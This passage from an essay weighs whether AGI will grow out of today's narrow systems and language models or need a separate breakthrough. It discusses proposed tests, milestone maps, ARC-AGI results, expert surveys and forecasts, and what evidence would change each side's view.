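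Testers would also have to look for an explanation, not just a formula that fits. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall made Newton's inverse-square law fit Mercury's orbit by changing the exponent from 2 to about 2.00000016. The change explained nothing, and better measurements of the Moon's motion later ruled it out. A program could find Hall's number by trial and error. General relativity also correctly predicts how much the Sun bends starlight, which nobody had measured in 1911, so testers could check whether the machine's theory did the same.

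A pass would be strong evidence for the continuity view, but a failure would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pass is 20 percent likely on the continuity view and 1 percent likely on the independence view. A pass would raise an undecided person's estimate of the continuity view from 50 percent to 95 percent, while a failure would lower it only to 45 percent. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, so the test demands far more than ordinary people can do.

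### Early-warning milestones

In a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, suggested some early warnings that human-level AI is approaching: machines that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, and AI doctors.

Machines have partly reached all three. AI agents can now write training code, prepare data and run experiments, but OpenAI and Anthropic both report that people still choose most of the goals. Waymo has carried passengers without a human driver since 2020, though only inside areas it has chosen and mapped. In 2025 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system solved 85.5 percent of difficult published cases, while physicians working without books or colleagues solved 20 percent. But a doctor's work also includes examining patients and noticing what they leave out.

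Lists of milestones can include achievements that are likely on both views, such as self-driving cars. A company could meet that milestone by extending its service city by city, with detailed maps and remote staff, until cars drive themselves almost everywhere. Machines that formulate their own learning problems would be better evidence, because someone has to do that work before any narrow system can exist. If machines did it well in fields their developers had never considered, the independence view could no longer explain narrow success mainly by the work people do in formulating the problems.

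Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a more systematic method in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). They asked experts which milestones lay on the way to high-level machine intelligence, then drew a map with arrows from each milestone to those that depend on it. A milestone with many outgoing arrows makes a good canary, or early warning sign, because reaching it could make many others possible. Their examples were symbol-like representations and flexible memory, which lets a system store information and later retrieve and update it.

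Astra's shorthand for game rules is a clear case of symbol-like representation, at least in worlds with exact rules. Agents have only partly achieved flexible memory. They keep notes in files and revise them as they learn, but the model's weights don't change, and it loses most of what it learned in one game unless it finds the notes. The difference between 62.7 and 99.9 percent suggests that Cremer and Whittlestone were right to expect a lot from better memory.

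The map depends on the experts' judgment about what leads to what. If those experts all overlooked something that general intelligence needs, a machine could pass every milestone on the map and still lack it. A milestone is better evidence when a defender of the independence view has agreed beforehand that it would count.

### Can a narrow system pass any test?

Goertzel and Wigmore thought in 2011 that some narrow program would beat an unfinished AGI at any test, including learning to play an arbitrary video game. That test is very close to ARC-AGI-3.

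The ARC-AGI contests, where entrants may build systems specifically for the test, offer some support for this. In 2025 ARC Prize gave its top paper award to a network with 7 million weights, less than an eighth as many as AlexNet. It scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and it can only solve puzzles. A year later, a network with 76 million weights scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

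But the leading entries of 2026 included adapted general models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3. It uses an open language model, which tests guesses about each game and records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files. It did not train on the test games. Frieder deserves much of the credit for the score, which depended on many design choices, but those choices worked because the language model was already so capable. A system that depends on such a model is not what Goertzel and Wigmore meant by a simple program.

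The objection is much stronger against a single test that engineers can study for years than against many different tasks chosen only after the system is finished.

In the comments on the 2011 post, Richard Loosemore suggested asking how a system had acquired its skill. He would trust a robot that made coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen only if it had a history of learning to do so. Goertzel replied that a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually. That would be fraud, and auditors with access to the code and training records could look for it. Goertzel told another reader that researchers can look inside an artificial mind far more easily than inside a brain.

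Another reader proposed measuring progress by how well programs compress text. Goertzel expected tricks to bring small gains and only something like a human mind to bring large ones, with perhaps nothing feasible in between. Compressing text is mathematically almost the same problem as predicting the next word, and language models have since made enormous progress at it. They also became useful at thousands of other tasks, so much was feasible between simple tricks and a humanlike mind, whether or not it leads to AGI.

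### Can behavior reveal AGI at all?

Deutsch's more basic objection, as The Decoder reports it, is that nobody can test for AGI the way they test a piece of software. A software tester writes down what a program should do and checks that it does so. But an AGI could reject the task, so no list of correct outputs can define one. In his 2012 essay, Deutsch also gave the example of a brain in a vat with its inputs and outputs disconnected, which could go on thinking and creating explanations without any behavior.

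Behavior can be evidence of intelligence even though, as the vat example shows, the two aren't the same thing. Doctors can learn a lot from a patient who says where it hurts, even though a patient who can't move may also be in pain. Similarly, an AGI that refused to play ARC-AGI-3 would fail the test without lacking the ability. A failure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but a pass can still be informative.

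Deutsch's own standard is close to this. He says we know that people are general intelligences by telling their story, and the quantum gravity test he accepted from Altman requires such a story from a machine. The test therefore covers both behavior and the history behind it. The machine's own account would not be enough, because a language model can produce a convincing story about a choice it never made. Auditors can help with the history by checking whether the idea came from the training data or from a person's instructions.

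### What do experts expect?

Surveys of experts are weak evidence about the two views. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed about 475 people, most of them academics, in 2025, and 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. That answer fits both views, since many supporters of continuity would also have given it. Sutton, for example, thinks that AGI needs new ideas and that general learning methods lead toward it. The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed since March 2025, as developers have added far more reinforcement learning, tools and memory.

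Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, and the same chance that every *occupation* would be automated by 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date for tasks was 2060.

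Individuals at the leading companies forecast much shorter timelines. In October 2026, the Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and had said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." A month later, Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, according to Digg. Legg uses the term for an agent that can do the sorts of mental tasks people can typically do, which is less than Hassabis requires for AGI.

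Both men can see unreleased systems, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also work for a company that sells AI. Legg's forecast is unusually old, which counts in its favor. He published it at the end of 2011, centered it on 2028, and based it largely on the growth of computing power. If minimal AGI arrives around then, Legg will have done better by projecting a trend, as the continuity view permits, than those who said the trend was irrelevant. But thousands of people have made forecasts about AI, and some would come true by luck.

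### What would change each side's mind?

A supporter of the continuity view should become doubtful if models keep mastering the tasks their developers train them for but learn unfamiliar ones no more efficiently than before. Suppose that in 2030 AI does most office work, yet no model can use a new kind of software until its developer has collected thousands of examples. Each success would then look like the addition of one more task rather than progress toward general ability. It would also count against the view if people built AGI without using pretrained models or the methods behind them.

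Different defenders of the independence view would want different evidence. Larson would want a machine that explains surprising events from a few clues, in a field such as history or detective work where no computer can check its guesses. Deutsch would want a machine to choose its own problem and create a new explanation. Someone persuaded by Chollet's argument about efficiency could ask for a model that starts an unfamiliar job, learns from experience for several months and costs no more to train than a new employee. In each case the machine would also have to be developed from today's narrow systems or language models, since the independence view allows that AGI might be built another way.

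The hardest case to judge is a mixed one, in which someone adds a single new idea to a language model and the result is AGI. One side would credit the language model and the other the idea. Researchers could test this by trying the idea on a network with random weights instead. If it worked about as well after a similar amount of training, the language model would have contributed little. If the idea did nothing without a pretrained model, decades of work on narrow tasks would have supplied something that AGI needed. The two sides could agree on the terms of the experiment before anyone runs it.
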